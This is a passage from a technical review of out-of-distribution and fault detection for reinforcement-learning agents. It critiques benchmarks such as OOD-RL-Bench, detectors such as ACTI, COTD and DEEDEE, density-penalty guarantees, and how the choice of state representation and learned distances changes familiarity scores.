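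In the proof, the difference between true and imagined returns equals a sum of reward errors and next-state errors. The proof assumes that the next-state error is at most C · u + ε_approx, where u is the tanh penalty computed from the true density and C is a constant. Setting λ = γcC makes the penalty exactly large enough to cover the C · u term. Replacing the true density with the estimated one changes u by at most ε_density, because neither tanh nor max enlarges differences, so it adds an error of at most λε_density per step.

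The assumption about ε_density fails outside the support of the true density, but this can be partly repaired because the proof only needs the true and estimated penalties to be close. Where the true density is zero, the true penalty is 1. If the estimated log density is at least 3 nats below τ, the estimated penalty is above 0.995, so the penalties differ by less than 0.005 even though the error in log density is infinite. The guarantee is seriously threatened only if the estimator assigns high density to a region where the true density is zero. Optimizing the policy might lead it to such a region, because the estimated penalty is low there and the dynamics model may wrongly predict high rewards.

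A more serious problem is that the bound can treat an almost perfect next-state prediction as completely wrong. It compares the true and predicted distributions using any function with values between −1 and 1, however abruptly the function changes. The simulated robots are deterministic, so the true next state is a single point. If the model predicts 1.001 and the true value is 1.000, some function equals 1 at one point and −1 at the other, so the error is 2, the maximum. As a result, ε_approx has to be about 2 wherever the penalty is zero.

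If the largest reward is 1 and γ = 0.99, ε_approx = 2 subtracts 19,800 from the bound, although returns can only lie between −100 and 100. Even ε_approx = 0.01 would subtract 99. A version that considers only smooth functions could avoid this problem because it would count nearby predictions as nearly correct. The current bound explains why a density penalty might help but guarantees nothing useful for these robots.

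### Tuning with the simulator

The theory sets λ = γcC, but C is unknown, so Tumay and colleagues chose λ by experiment. They tried six values for each variant, with one training run per value, and evaluated each policy for 100 episodes in the simulator. MOBILE and SPOT got the same tuning budget, so the comparison is reasonably fair. However, the method was not fully offline, because choosing λ required running the candidate policies in the environment. Those trial runs could be dangerous on a real robot.

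The density estimators are also harder to compare because their chosen penalty weights, λ, differ. On Hopper with MOBILE, λ was 0.8 for RealNVP, 0.5 for the diffusion model and 0.3 for the other three, so a difference in returns may reflect the size of the penalty rather than the quality of the density estimate. Tumay and colleagues report that GORMPO is largely insensitive to λ, but their sensitivity test averages only two training runs.

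### The medical experiment

Tumay and colleagues also applied GORMPO to patients in cardiogenic shock, a condition in which the heart pumps too little blood. A mechanical pump supports the heart, and the policy has to lower the pump level gradually while keeping the patient stable. The dataset covers 379 patients. Each state contains 12 measurements at six time points, so with the pump level added, the density estimators work with 73 numbers.

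All five estimators detected shifted medical data well, and the continuous flow did best. It also produced the highest reward, which measures the patient's stability, and the fewest large changes in pump level among the GORMPO variants. RealNVP had the best score for lowering the pump level at the right times. These results come from ten training runs, so a single bad run would affect them less than it would affect the robot results.

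The VAE and the diffusion model led to lower rewards, although both were good detectors. Their penalty stayed at zero throughout training, whereas on Hopper the diffusion model supposedly succeeded by penalizing almost everything. Its effect seems to depend on where the threshold lies relative to the imagined states, which the AUROC does not measure.

Tumay and colleagues evaluated these policies in a "digital twin", a neural network that predicts how a patient's measurements will change, and did not use them to treat patients. The simulator is probably least accurate for unstable patients with little pump support, who are rare in the data and are also the patients the density penalty is supposed to protect. Tumay and colleagues accept that the simulation limits what they can conclude about clinical safety.

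### Does better detection give better policies?

Tumay and colleagues conclude that better detection generally goes with better returns. The estimator they judged best at detection also had the best return on HalfCheetah, Walker2d and the medical task, but not on Hopper. If detection and returns were unrelated, the best detector of the five estimators would also have the best return on at least three of the four tasks only about 3% of the time.

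That figure overstates the evidence. On Walker2d, RealNVP leads by one point, which is less than the variation between its training runs. The diffusion model scored only one point lower despite being a poor detector. On the medical task, the winner depends on which outcome is used. On HalfCheetah, choosing the VAE as the best detector took some judgment, because the choice rested partly on its consistency across several detection measures.

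The results better support the narrower conclusion that a penalty can work only if it is active on some imagined transitions and not on others. The VAE and the diffusion model had good AUROCs on the medical data, but their penalties did not meet this requirement. DOSER was also sensitive to the choice of its percentile threshold.

To test how well different estimators detect unfamiliar transitions, one could train a policy with each and set the thresholds so that every estimator penalizes the same share of imagined transitions. On a simulated robot, one could also check whether low density coincides with large errors in the dynamics model's predictions, since running the simulator from the same state with the same action gives the true next state. Comparing the density penalty with a constant penalty and a randomly assigned one of the same average size would show how much of any improvement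 comes from the density.

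## Detection tests on agents while they act

GORMPO's detection test added noise to recorded states and actions, and no agent acted on the noisy data. When an agent does act, each action affects the states that follow, so the effect of a fault can grow, fade or stay hidden. A more direct test runs a trained policy, introduces a fault at a known step and checks whether a detector's score rises.

### Comparing a faulty run with a clean one

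A detector's score can rise during an episode even if nothing is wrong. Suppose a detector gives every state in the first third of a normal landing a score of 1 and every later state a score of 2, because states near the ground are harder to model. If a fault begins right at the end of the first third and the tester compares scores before and after it, the AUROC is 1 even if the fault has no effect.

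Matched-time evaluation removes this error. In OOD-RL-Bench, Mittag and colleagues pair each faulty run with a clean run from the same random seed and compare their scores at the same steps after the onset. In the example, both sets of scores contain only 2s, so the AUROC is 0.5. Drift after the onset still spreads the scores out, but it no longer shifts one set relative to the other.

They also measured the drift by labeling the later steps of fault-free lunar-lander runs as faulty. A detector without drift would have an AUROC of 0.5 on this test. The detector that estimates a Lyapunov exponent, which is the rate at which neighboring trajectories separate, reached 0.812. On real faults, its AUROC was 0.901 when they compared steps before and after the onset, but only 0.539 when they compared steps at matched times.

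The kernel density estimate (KDE) drifted in the opposite direction, with an AUROC of 0.376, so later states looked more familiar. This is probably because successful flights all end near the landing pad at low speed, where many recorded states are similar. A before-and-after comparison would therefore understate KDE's performance.

Matched-time AUROC measures how much information a score contains about a fault. An alarm based on that score may perform differently, because a deployed agent has no fault-free copy to compare with.

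### Nine faults in a lunar lander

OOD-RL-Bench uses a single trained policy that lands reliably. Mittag and colleagues fitted eight detectors on its clean flights and ran twenty test episodes for each of nine faults. Each fault began at step 166 of an episode that lasted at most 500 steps. They applied five of the faults to the recorded observations after the flight and the other four during the flight. The delay in the table is the average number of steps before the best-ranking detector raised an alarm, and 334 means that it never did.

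| Fault | When applied | Best detector | AUROC | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise on every reading | After flight | Window features | 0.999 | 0.1 |
| Readings drop to zero at random | After flight | Window features | 0.998 | 0.9 |
| Some readings shuffled in time | After flight | Window features | 0.999 | 0.0 |
| Abrupt shift of all readings | After flight | KDE | 0.997 | 0.0 |
| Readings arrive late | After flight | Dynamics ensemble | 0.697 | 322.8 |
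| Engine command sticks | In flight | KDE | 0.919 | 45.3 |
| All movements scaled up | In flight | Dynamics ensemble | 0.927 | 297.3 |
| Movements scaled up for one action | In flight | Dynamics ensemble | 0.636 | 334.0 |
| Scaling that grows over 200 steps | In flight | Dynamics ensemble | 0.869 | 326.1 |

The dynamics ensemble, PEDM, uses several networks to predict a Gaussian distribution over the next state from the current state and action. It draws candidate next states from all the networks, and its score is the squared distance from the actual next state to the closest candidate. If the candidates are 0.38, 0.41 and 0.44 and the actual next state is 0.40, the score is 0.0001. The window-feature detector instead computes statistics such as averages and slopes over recent steps.

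The average AUROC over the nine faults was 0.874 for the dynamics ensemble, 0.839 for window features, 0.730 for KDE, 0.705 for an autoencoder and 0.649 for Mahalanobis distance. These averages depend on which faults were tested, and KDE would have ranked higher with more abrupt shifts and fewer changes to the dynamics.

KDE leads on the stuck engine because the lander repeats the wrong action and soon drifts into unusual states. KDE detects those states, not the engine fault itself. The drift takes time, so any score based on the current state will rate the first faulty steps as normal. To catch 95% of the faulty steps, KDE would have to flag 51% of the clean ones.

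Changing observations after the flight also makes some tests unrealistic. The policy never receives the noisy or delayed readings, so the lander keeps flying normally. A policy that acted on delayed readings would probably steer badly and reach unfamiliar states, which might make the fault easier to detect.

### Good ranking with late alarms

The dynamics ensemble was the best detector at ranking faulty steps above clean ones but the slowest to raise an alarm, with an average delay of 272 steps. Mittag and colleagues set its threshold at the highest score in held-out clean data, whereas most other detectors used a high percentile. A faulty step can easily score above the clean run at the same moment and still fall below that threshold, so it raises no alarm.

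Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026), in *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning*, a follow-up to OOD-RL-Bench, instead used the 95th percentile of clean scores as the threshold. With this threshold, the dynamics ensemble's average delay was only 12.5 steps. The two studies used different sets of faults, but the threshold probably explains much of the difference in delay.

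The lower threshold triggers many false alarms, on about 5% of clean steps, or 25 in a 500-step episode. If these alarms were independent, the first would come about 19 steps after the onset on average, even if the fault had no effect. In practice false alarms cluster, which lengthens that wait, so a delay of 12.5 steps is still some evidence of detection. Reporting the delay on fault-free runs as well would make such figures easier to interpret.

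### KDE and Mahalanobis distance in six environments

The follow-up covers ten separately trained policies in each of six simulated environments: the lunar lander, Acrobot (a two-link pendulum), three robots that walk or run, and a simplified version of the game Breakout. A fixed random projection turns each Breakout screen into 128 numbers.

Mittag and colleagues chose the strength of each fault before testing any detector, based on how much the fault changed the trajectories. The same fault setting can have very different effects in different environments, and choosing it after seeing the results could favor one method. Of 54 combinations of fault and environment, 39 met their criteria. Only four faults met them in all six environments: noise, readings that drop to zero, abrupt shifts and stuck actuators. The table gives the average AUROC for these four over five levels of strength. ACTI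 is the detector Mittag and colleagues propose.

| Environment | Numbers per state | KDE | Mahalanobis | Autoencoder | Dynamics ensemble | ACTI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acrobot | 6 | 0.696 | 0.645 | 0.780 | 0.904 | 0.951 |
| LunarLander | 8 | 0.816 | 0.753 | 0.808 | 0.885 | 0.934 |
| HalfCheetah | 17 | 0.769 | 0.890 | 0.923 | 0.969 | 0.986 |
| Ant | 27 | 0.652 | 0.916 | 0.926 | 0.961 | 0.982 |
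| Humanoid | 45 | 0.666 | 0.959 | 0.939 | 0.981 | 0.988 |
| Breakout | 128 | 0.693 | 0.797 | 0.788 | 0.805 | 0.909 |
| Mean | | 0.715 | 0.827 | 0.861 | 0.917 | 0.958 |

From LunarLander to Ant, KDE's score fell from 0.816 to 0.652, while the score for Mahalanobis distance rose from 0.753 to 0.916. Dimension alone can't explain KDE's results, because KDE did worse on Acrobot, which has 6 numbers per state, than on HalfCheetah, which has 17. Mahalanobis distance detected the faults on Ant well using only single states, so those states contained information that KDE must have lost.

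The rise in Mahalanobis distance is expected when faults affect many coordinates at once. Suppose the coordinates are independent Gaussians and noise raises the variance of each from 1 to 1.25. The AUROC of Mahalanobis distance is then about 0.62 with 8 coordinates and 0.72 with 27, because each coordinate adds a little evidence. The AUROC of a good density estimate would rise in the same way.

One likely reason KDE did not gain is that its kernels have the same width in every direction. Suppose two coordinates each have variance 1 and their correlation is 0.99, so their difference hardly varies. Independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.3 raises the average squared Mahalanobis distance in that narrow direction from 1 to 10. With a bandwidth of 0.5, the kernels blur the narrow direction so much that the same noise lowers the log density by only about 0.17 nats on average.

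The results for shuffled readings support this explanation. This fault leaves each coordinate's values normal and disrupts only how the coordinates relate to each other and change over time. On Humanoid, KDE scored 0.531, close to chance, while Mahalanobis distance scored 0.906.

Subsampling may also have hurt KDE, which Mittag and colleagues fitted on only some of the stored states to limit computation. The time per query was nearly the same in all six environments, between 34 and 42 microseconds, so they probably kept a similar number of states in each. The effect of subsampling depends on the shape of the data. Keeping a tenth of the states lengthens the typical nearest-neighbor distance by only 9% if they spread evenly through 27 dimensions, but more than doubles it if they lie on a three-dimensional surface.

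A third possible cause is the small constant ε in the score −log(p + ε), if the follow-up kept it. With 2,000 stored states and a bandwidth of 0.5, if a query differs from its closest stored state by one bandwidth in every coordinate, that state contributes about 10⁻⁶ to the density in 8 dimensions but only about 10⁻¹² in 27. If ε were 10⁻¹⁰, many clean and faulty states on Ant would get almost the same score, and ties pull the AUROC toward 0.5. Refitting KDE three times, once with all the states, once with rescaled states and once without ε, would separate the three causes.

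Mahalanobis distance did poorly on Acrobot, where it scored 0.645. Acrobot's state gives the sine and cosine of each joint angle, so each real pair lies on a circle. A fault that sets both numbers to zero puts the reading at the center of the circle, which is impossible for a real joint but may be close to the mean of the data, where the distance is smallest.

### Where ACTI's lead comes from

ACTI trains one network to predict the next state from the current state and action, and another to predict the current state from the next state and the same action. It subtracts the log-likelihood of the backward prediction from that of the forward one. ACTI then measures how many clean standard deviations this difference is from its clean average at the same step of the episode, and averages the result over the last 20 steps.

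The backward network was unnecessary. ACTI-Forward, a version with only the forward network, raised alarms about two steps earlier than the version with both, and its AUROC was not significantly different. Mittag and colleagues therefore recommend ACTI-Forward. They note that without this control they would have credited the wrong part of the method.

Averaging over time helped much more. At medium fault strength, averaging scores over 20 steps instead of using a single step raised the mean AUROC from 0.929 to 0.969. This gain of 0.040 is about as large as ACTI's lead over the dynamics ensemble, which scores each step separately. With the same averaging, the ensemble might therefore do nearly as well as ACTI, although it would still take over 100 times as long to score a step.

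The comparison also puts KDE and Mahalanobis distance at a disadvantage because they judge single states. Adding context can apparently improve a static score a great deal, though not in every environment. Mittag and colleagues tested a Mahalanobis distance on states and actions together, with ACTI's step-by-step calibration and averaging. It scored 0.871 on Acrobot, compared with 0.645 for the plain version, but only 0.683 on LunarLander, where the plain version scored 0.753.

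Step-by-step calibration works because every test episode starts at step 0 and follows roughly the same course. A warehouse robot that runs all day has no such schedule, so it would need a profile based on the phase of its task.

Giving ACTI the action raised its AUROC by only 0.010 over a version that predicts the next state from the current state alone. An earlier pilot, which used one policy and compared steps within the same episode, had suggested a gain of 0.09. The policies in the study choose nearly the same action whenever they are in the same state, so the action adds little information beyond the state. The action could matter more for a policy that acts more randomly.

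### Changed dynamics in familiar states

A score based only on states cannot detect a fault that leaves every state familiar. Suppose a point on a line normally moves by exactly the chosen action, and the dataset covers the range from 0 to 0.4 well. A fault halves every movement, so an action of 0.1 moves the point from 0.30 to 0.35 instead of 0.40. Both 0.30 and 0.35 are familiar, but the error of 0.05 in predicting the next state reveals the fault.

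Conversely, a state-only score can catch cases that a dynamics model misses. If someone pushes the point to 1.2 and the next action moves it to 1.3 as usual, a dynamics model that has learned the rule predicts this correctly. The transition looks normal, although the policy may act poorly at 1.2.

The follow-up also reports faults that met the criteria only in some environments. These give a clearer picture of what state-only scores miss:

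| Fault | Environment | KDE | Mahalanobis | Dynamics ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Readings arrive late | LunarLander | 0.509 | 0.504 | 0.733 |
| Readings arrive late | Breakout | 0.481 | 0.482 | 0.540 |
| Movements scaled up | LunarLander | 0.602 | 0.545 | 0.790 |
| Movements scaled up | Acrobot | 0.554 | 0.537 | 0.948 |
| Movements scaled up | Breakout | 0.784 | 0.835 | 0.727 |
| Scaling that grows slowly | LunarLander | 0.556 | 0.533 | 0.729 |
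| Some readings shuffled in time | LunarLander | 0.647 | 0.600 | 0.932 |

In OOD-RL-Bench, Mittag and colleagues expected state-only scores to miss late readings, and these results confirm it. Each late reading is a real state from a few steps earlier, so its density is normal. On LunarLander, even the version of ACTI that ignores actions scored only 0.517, because late readings still follow one another in their usual order. A detector can identify them because they don't match the actions recorded at the same time.

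Scaled movements in Breakout are an exception, since both state-only scores did better there than the dynamics ensemble. The fault rescales changes in the observation rather than in the game, so it probably creates combinations of numbers that no real screen would produce.

Neither benchmark cleanly tests an unfamiliar state with unchanged dynamics, such as one caused by an unusual starting position or a single push. Noise, shifts and stuck commands all alter the states and also disturb the relation between one reading, the recorded action and the next reading, which favors detectors that predict transitions. But unfamiliar states with unchanged dynamics are the main concern for an agent trained on an offline dataset, because its policy can fail in states the dataset lacks even when every sensor and motor works.

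### Separate tests for states and environments

Prashant, Easwaran and colleagues (2025), in *Guaranteeing Out-Of-Distribution Detection in Deep RL via Transition Estimation*, test the two problems separately. In state-based cases, the agent reaches a state that it rarely saw in training. In environment-based cases, the states look the same but the transitions have changed. (Their first category also includes states whose outcomes are very random, which more data would not make predictable.)

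COTD, the detector by Prashant and colleagues, uses five conditional VAEs trained to reconstruct the next state given the current one. It raises an alarm only if all five reconstruction errors exceed a threshold. For the state-based test, they left the environment unchanged and compared often-visited states with rare ones, such as high-velocity states. For the environment-based test, they changed physical constants such as gravity or perturbed the agent's actions.

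| Environment | Rare states | Changed environment |
|---|---|---|
| LunarLander | 0.852 | 0.762 |
| Ant | 0.936 | 0.814 |
| Pendulum | 0.797 | 0.733 |
| CartPole | 0.771 | 0.747 |

In all four environments, COTD had a higher AUROC for rare states than for altered versions of the environment, but the rare states may have been easier to detect. They were extreme by design, while some of the altered versions barely differed from the original. In LunarLander, for instance, gravity ranged from −0.1 to −12, and the training value was −10. UBOOD, an older method that measures uncertainty about the value of a state, did about as well as COTD on rare states in LunarLander (0.850) and better in Pendulum (0.823). Prashant and colleagues did not test a kernel density or a nearest-neighbor distance, so these results don't show which familiarity score finds rare states best.

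The guarantee in the paper's title applies only to false alarms. COTD uses conformal prediction, which sets an alarm threshold from the ranked scores of a calibration set. This controls how often new clean transitions trigger an alarm, provided they behave like the calibration transitions. The calibration set contains no faults, so there is no guarantee on how often COTD detects them.

Prashant and colleagues claim a guaranteed detection rate of 1 − δ. For a 95% rate (δ = 0.05), the printed algorithm sets the threshold at the 5th percentile of the errors on clean transitions. A single VAE would then flag about 95% of clean transitions, and at least 95% of faulty ones only if faults don't lower the errors. Requiring all five VAEs to agree reduces false alarms but can also miss more faults. If the five errors were independent, a fault that left them unchanged would trigger an alarm only 77%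 of the time. Prashant and colleagues acknowledge that a high guaranteed detection rate brings a high false-alarm rate.

### Two features from a short window

A detector can also look for changes over a few steps without a dynamics model. For each coordinate, *DEEDEE* (Aljaafari, Torr and colleagues, 2025) computes the average reading over a ten-step window and a Gaussian kernel similarity between the latest reading and the nine before it. The similarity falls when the signal changes quickly. A separate isolation forest for each coordinate then scores these two numbers together. The forest splits the data with random cuts and counts points that end up alone after few cuts as anomalous.

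DEEDEE trained in about 2 seconds, compared with 4 minutes for the dynamics ensemble and 20 minutes for DEXTER, which extracts 794 features per window. The detectors were tested on a simulated cart and pole with light noise added to the observations, where each step's noise depended on the step before. DEEDEE had an AUROC of 0.90, compared with 0.81 for DEXTER and 0.55 for the dynamics ensemble.

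The ranking was different for severe changes in the dynamics of a simulated reaching arm. The dynamics ensemble scored at least 0.95 on four of the five changes, while DEEDEE scored between 0.65 and 0.72 on those four. DEEDEE was far behind on these changes, although Aljaafari and colleagues describe it as closely rivaling the other methods in these tests.

DEEDEE's evaluation labels the steps before the fault as normal and those after it as anomalous, so natural drift over an episode can affect the results. The window average is especially vulnerable because it changes whenever the arm settles near its target. When the reaching arm's dynamics were changed, the average alone scored between 0.63 and 0.70, while the kernel similarity alone was close to chance. Tests that compare faulty and fault-free episodes at the same time steps would be necessary to tell how much of DEEDEE's performance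 reflects the faults.

Because each forest handles one coordinate, DEEDEE can also miss readings that are normal separately but impossible together. For example, a walking robot's knee and hip angles might each stay within their usual ranges and change at their usual speeds, but form a combination that never occurs in the data. KDE and Mahalanobis distance can detect such combinations because they score the whole state.

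### Robot failures and evidence from deployment

For robots that learn from demonstrations, the practical use of detection tests is to tell whether the task is about to fail. *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (2025) introduces FAIL-Detect, which uses only successful runs to fit and calibrate its scores. It treats failure detection as finding unfamiliar inputs in a sequence and sets its thresholds by conformal prediction. Of the scores compared, the learned ones were mostly effective, particularly one based on a flow density estimator. FAIL-Detect also detected failures faster and more accurately than earlier methods.

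This is encouraging for flows after their poor results on images, but detecting failures is a different task from detecting unfamiliar states. A robot that confidently picks up the wrong familiar object fails without entering an unfamiliar state. As with COTD, calibrating only on successful runs cannot guarantee a detection rate.

An unfamiliar observation can also be harmless. *Failure Identification in Imitation Learning Via Statistical and Semantic Filtering* (2026) presents FIDeL, which compares each observation with stored encodings of expert demonstrations. If the anomaly score exceeds a conformal threshold, a vision-language model (a network that interprets images and text) classifies the anomaly as harmless or as a threat to the task. For example, a new object at the edge of the table might raise the score above the threshold but be classified as harmless. Because the score only selects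 observations for this second check, a moderate number of false alarms is acceptable if the check is reliable and fast enough.

Very little of this evidence bears on deployed systems. OOD-RL-Bench, its follow-up, COTD and DEEDEE all use simulators, and the testers chose the faults. Mittag and colleagues acknowledge that their simulations leave out real sensor noise, hardware wear and combined faults, and that every fault begins abruptly at a fixed step. The tests also contain a far higher proportion of faulty steps than normal operation would. In OOD-RL-Bench, about two-thirds of each faulty episode comes after the fault begins, whereas a working robot may run for weeks without one. Alarm logs from such a robot would be much better evidence of how useful these scores are in practice, if they came with an engineer's judgment of each alarm and a record of the failures that triggered no alarm.

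## How the choice of state representation changes the score

A detector computes a density or a distance from a vector called the state representation, and the choice of representation alone can reverse which of two states looks more familiar. Acrobot's state, for example, gives the sine and cosine of each joint angle, which probably made readings that drop to zero hard for Mahalanobis distance to detect. A state that listed the angles themselves would hold the same information but produce different scores.

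### Density depends on coordinates

Suppose a state is a number x between 0 and 1 with density 2x. The density is 1.8 at x = 0.9 and 0.2 at x = 0.1, so 0.9 looks nine times as familiar. Now suppose the dataset records y = x⁴ instead. No information is lost, because x is the fourth root of y. The density of y is

p(y) = 2x / (4x³) = 1/(2x²),

where 4x³ is the rate at which y changes with x. This is about 0.62 for the state x = 0.9 and 50 for x = 0.1, so the order reverses.

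States between x = 0.05 and x = 0.15 hold 2% of the probability in both descriptions, but the interval they occupy is 0.1 long in x and only 0.0005 long in y. Density is probability per unit of length, so squeezing the same states into a shorter interval raises their density without making them more common.

Ordinary design choices can have the same effect. A depth sensor might report the distance to a wall or the inverse of that distance. If the distance is spread evenly between 1 and 10 meters, all distances in that range have equal density. When the same data is expressed as inverse distance, the density at 10 meters is 100 times the density at 1 meter.

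Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, argue from such cases that model errors cannot be the only reason density-based detectors fail. They propose that, with unlimited data and a perfect model, a detector should classify a state the same way under any continuous, invertible change of coordinates. Density thresholds and typicality tests both violate this principle. With y = x² in the example above, every state has a density of exactly 1, so neither method can distinguish between states.

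They also prove that a change of coordinates can produce almost any ranking. For a positive density p and a desired score s that is continuous and stays above some positive number, they replace one coordinate x with

z = ∫₀ˣ p(t)/s(t) dt.

The density in the new coordinates is then s. Suppose p = 2x, and s is 2 for states below 0.5 and 0.5 for states above it, with a short smooth transition between them. The new coordinate shrinks the lower half of the range to a length of about 0.125 and stretches the upper half to about 1.5. The lower half holds a quarter of the probability, but its density is now four times that of the upper half.

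A change of representation can alter which states have high density even when the overall distribution is fixed in advance. In two or more dimensions, Le Lan and Dinh construct a transformation that swaps the densities of a normal point and an anomalous one but leaves the overall distribution unchanged. So even if the codes of a VAE or flow follow a standard Gaussian, as intended, familiar states are not guaranteed to have the high-density codes.

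These constructions are designed to mislead a detector, and Le Lan and Dinh acknowledge that few people design input features that way. They also give a less contrived example with colored pixels. Nearly all the pixels are shades of black spread over a large volume of color values, about one in 1,000 is white, and one in 10,000 is a particular dark gray. The white pixels are easy to see, but they all fall in a tiny volume, so their density equals that of the black ones. A density threshold flags only the dark gray pixels, which are hard to tell from black.

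The proofs assume that the density is positive everywhere. If some states are impossible under the process that generated the data, they stay impossible in any invertible coordinates, so a perfect test of whether a state is possible would not depend on the representation. But no finite dataset allows such a test, and even slight Gaussian sensor noise makes every reading possible.

A ratio of two densities is also unaffected by the choice of coordinates, because changing coordinates multiplies both densities at a given state by the same factor. If the background density is uniform in x, the ratio of the data density to the background density is 1.8 at x = 0.9 and 0.2 at x = 0.1. In y, the background density is 0.34 and 250 at these two states, but the ratios are the same. The designer has to choose the background density, which amounts to guessing where unfamiliar states will occur. Le Lan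 and Dinh consider this an improvement because it makes the assumption explicit.

In control, a familiarity score should reflect how well the recorded experience applies to the current state. Coordinates are therefore better suited to the score if they place two states close together when the same action has similar consequences in both. Physical coordinates sometimes come close to doing this, but the same action can have different consequences on either side of a wall, and changing the units of one coordinate can change which states count as close.

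### Units and irrelevant coordinates

Multiplying a coordinate by a constant multiplies the true density at every state by the same factor, so the ranking of states doesn't change. But it can change the rankings produced by nearest-neighbor distances and by kernel estimates that use a single bandwidth across coordinates. Suppose a query differs from record A only by 0.5 meters in position, and from record B only by 1 radian in tilt. With position in meters, A is the nearest neighbor, at a distance of 0.5 compared with 1 for B. If position is in centimeters, the distance to A becomes 50, and B is the nearest neighbor.

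Dividing each coordinate by its standard deviation removes the dependence on units but makes the score depend on how much each coordinate happened to vary in the dataset. If the demonstrator kept one joint locked, its readings might vary only by sensor noise of 0.001 radians. After rescaling, a movement of 0.01 radians counts as ten standard deviations. That movement could reasonably trigger an alarm for unfamiliar states, since the joint never moved in the dataset, but a method for checking whether the policy's actions still work should probably ignore it.

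Irrelevant coordinates make the distance less sensitive to relevant ones, even when all coordinates have the same scale. If one relevant variable moves three standard deviations from its mean, the expected squared distance to a random stored state rises by 9. Including 49 irrelevant Gaussian coordinates adds an average of 98 to the squared distance, with a standard deviation of about 20. The unfamiliar query is then farther than a familiar one from a random stored state in only about 61% of comparisons. Mahalanobis distance is measured from the mean, which avoids the variation among stored states, but its AUROC is still only about 0.7, compared with 0.997 for the relevant variable alone.

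Even a perfect density does not solve this problem, because the same change lowers the log density by 4.5 nats, while ordinary variation in the irrelevant coordinates moves it up or down by about 5 nats. Leaving those coordinates out solves it, but this requires knowing which ones they are, and a fault may affect a coordinate that never mattered before.

### Learning a distance from rewards

Dadashi, Rezaeifar and colleagues (2021), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Pseudometric Learning*, let the recorded transitions determine which differences count. Their method, PLOFF, compares two state-action pairs by their rewards and by what follows:

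d(s₁, a₁; s₂, a₂) = |r₁ − r₂| + γ · E[d(s₁′, a′; s₂′, a′)],

where a′ is a random action, the same one in both next states. If the rewards are 1 and 0.8, the next pairs are on average 0.5 apart and γ = 0.99, the distance is 0.2 + 0.495, or about 0.7. The definition refers to itself, but applying it repeatedly converges because each round shrinks the largest remaining error by at least the factor γ. The result is a pseudometric, which means that two different pairs can be at distance zero.

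PLOFF trains a network to encode each state-action pair as 32 numbers so that the Euclidean distance between two encodings approximates d. During policy training, it adds a bonus of Q · exp(−βd), where d is now the distance from the policy's action in a recorded state to the nearest recorded pair and β sets how fast the bonus falls. With β = 0.5, a pair at distance 2 gets 37% of the full bonus. As with PRDC, the states come from the dataset, so the bonus measures the familiarity of the action more than that of the state.

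Dadashi and colleagues also ran PLOFF with a Euclidean distance on states and actions, and ran the underlying algorithm without a bonus. The table shows D4RL scores averaged over ten training runs.

| Datasets | No bonus | Euclidean distance | Learned distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 walking and running | 7.3 | 47.0 | 48.0 |
| 12 hand manipulation | −0.6 | 43.2 | 45.0 |

The choice of distance changed PLOFF's scores very little compared with the large effect of staying close to the data. On the manipulation tasks, the learned distance's entire advantage over the Euclidean distance comes from one dataset, expert demonstrations of moving a ball, where it scored 107.0 against 77.3. On the other 11 manipulation datasets, the Euclidean distance scored slightly higher on average. Dadashi and colleagues expect the learned distance to matter more for camera images, but their tasks all supply the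 state as physical measurements.

The learned distance fails when rewards are sparse. If every recorded reward is zero, a distance of zero between all pairs of states satisfies the definition, so every pair looks equally familiar. In a small maze with one rewarded cell, the network tended to merge cells far from the reward. The definition's use of random actions causes a similar problem. Two states may look alike because random behavior rarely reaches the goal from either, even though a skilled policy could reach it from only one.

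Convergence to the intended distance also requires a deterministic environment. If an action gives a reward of 0 or 1 with equal probability, two sampled transitions from the same state-action pair differ in reward by 0.5 on average. Training on these samples would then give the pair a positive distance from itself.

### Learning a distance from time

A Laplacian representation doesn't use rewards. It places states close together if the agent passed from one to the other within a few steps. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *No More Pesky Hyperparameters*, use it because two positions on opposite sides of a wall may be centimeters apart and yet require a long detour. They train a network ψ to minimize the sum of two terms:

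‖ψ(s_t) − ψ(s_{t+1})‖² for consecutive states, and

(ψ(s_i)ᵀψ(s_j))² − ‖ψ(s_i)‖² − ‖ψ(s_j)‖² for random pairs.

Minimizing the first term brings the codes of successive states closer together, while minimizing the second moves the codes of random pairs apart. If two randomly paired states both have the code (1, 0), the second term is 1 − 1 − 1 = −1. If one has (0, 1) instead, the term is −2, so separating the codes lowers the loss by 1. For consecutive states, the same separation would raise the first term from 0 to 2, so training keeps their codes close. The implementation also treats states several steps apart as close, with a probability that falls by 20% for each additional step.

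Zhao and colleagues use this distance in a simulator built from recorded transitions, rather than to detect unfamiliar states on a running agent. They use the simulator to choose hyperparameters, such as the learning rate, for an agent that will keep learning after deployment. When the agent takes an action, the simulator finds the three most similar recorded states in which that action was taken and returns the outcome of one of them. If even the closest is beyond a threshold, the simulator ends the episode with the lowest return in the dataset. This threshold tests familiarity, but mainly of actions, because the simulator visits only recorded states.

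Experiments in Acrobot and Puddle World compared this distance with Euclidean distance on the raw states, using 30 datasets for each comparison. In Puddle World, a point has to cross a square while avoiding puddles. The raw distance produced more outliers, meaning hyperparameter choices whose performance was far from the usual result, but it still did better than a simulator based on a neural network. These experiments are a weak test of the representation's main advantage because Puddle World has no walls, and a maze would be a better test.

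A distance based on time is the same in both directions, even though a robot may fall within five steps and need 50 to get up. It also depends on the behavior policy. If no recorded trajectory connects two regions, training pushes them apart even if a single action would take the agent from one to the other.

### Penalizing distance in learned features

Instead of learning a distance, a method can take features from a network trained for something else and measure Euclidean distance between them. Shrestha, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *DeepAveragers*, build a finite decision problem, called a DAC-MDP, out of the dataset in this way. For a state and an action, they find the k nearest recorded states with the same action. The modeled reward is the average of

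rᵢ − C · dᵢ,

where rᵢ is the neighbor's recorded reward, dᵢ its distance and C the cost of distance. The modeled next state is one of the neighbors' recorded next states. Suppose k = 2, the rewards are 1 and 0.6 and the distances are 0.1 and 0.3. With C = 1, the modeled reward is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. With C = 10, it is −1.2, and the policy will probably choose another action.

The running agent uses the same calculation in states missing from the dataset, whereas PLOFF does not. In the model, an agent outside the data always returns to a recorded state one step later, because every modeled next state comes from the dataset. The penalty C · d has to account for any errors this causes. If all the actions have equally distant neighbors, the penalty lowers their values by the same amount and no longer affects which action the agent chooses.

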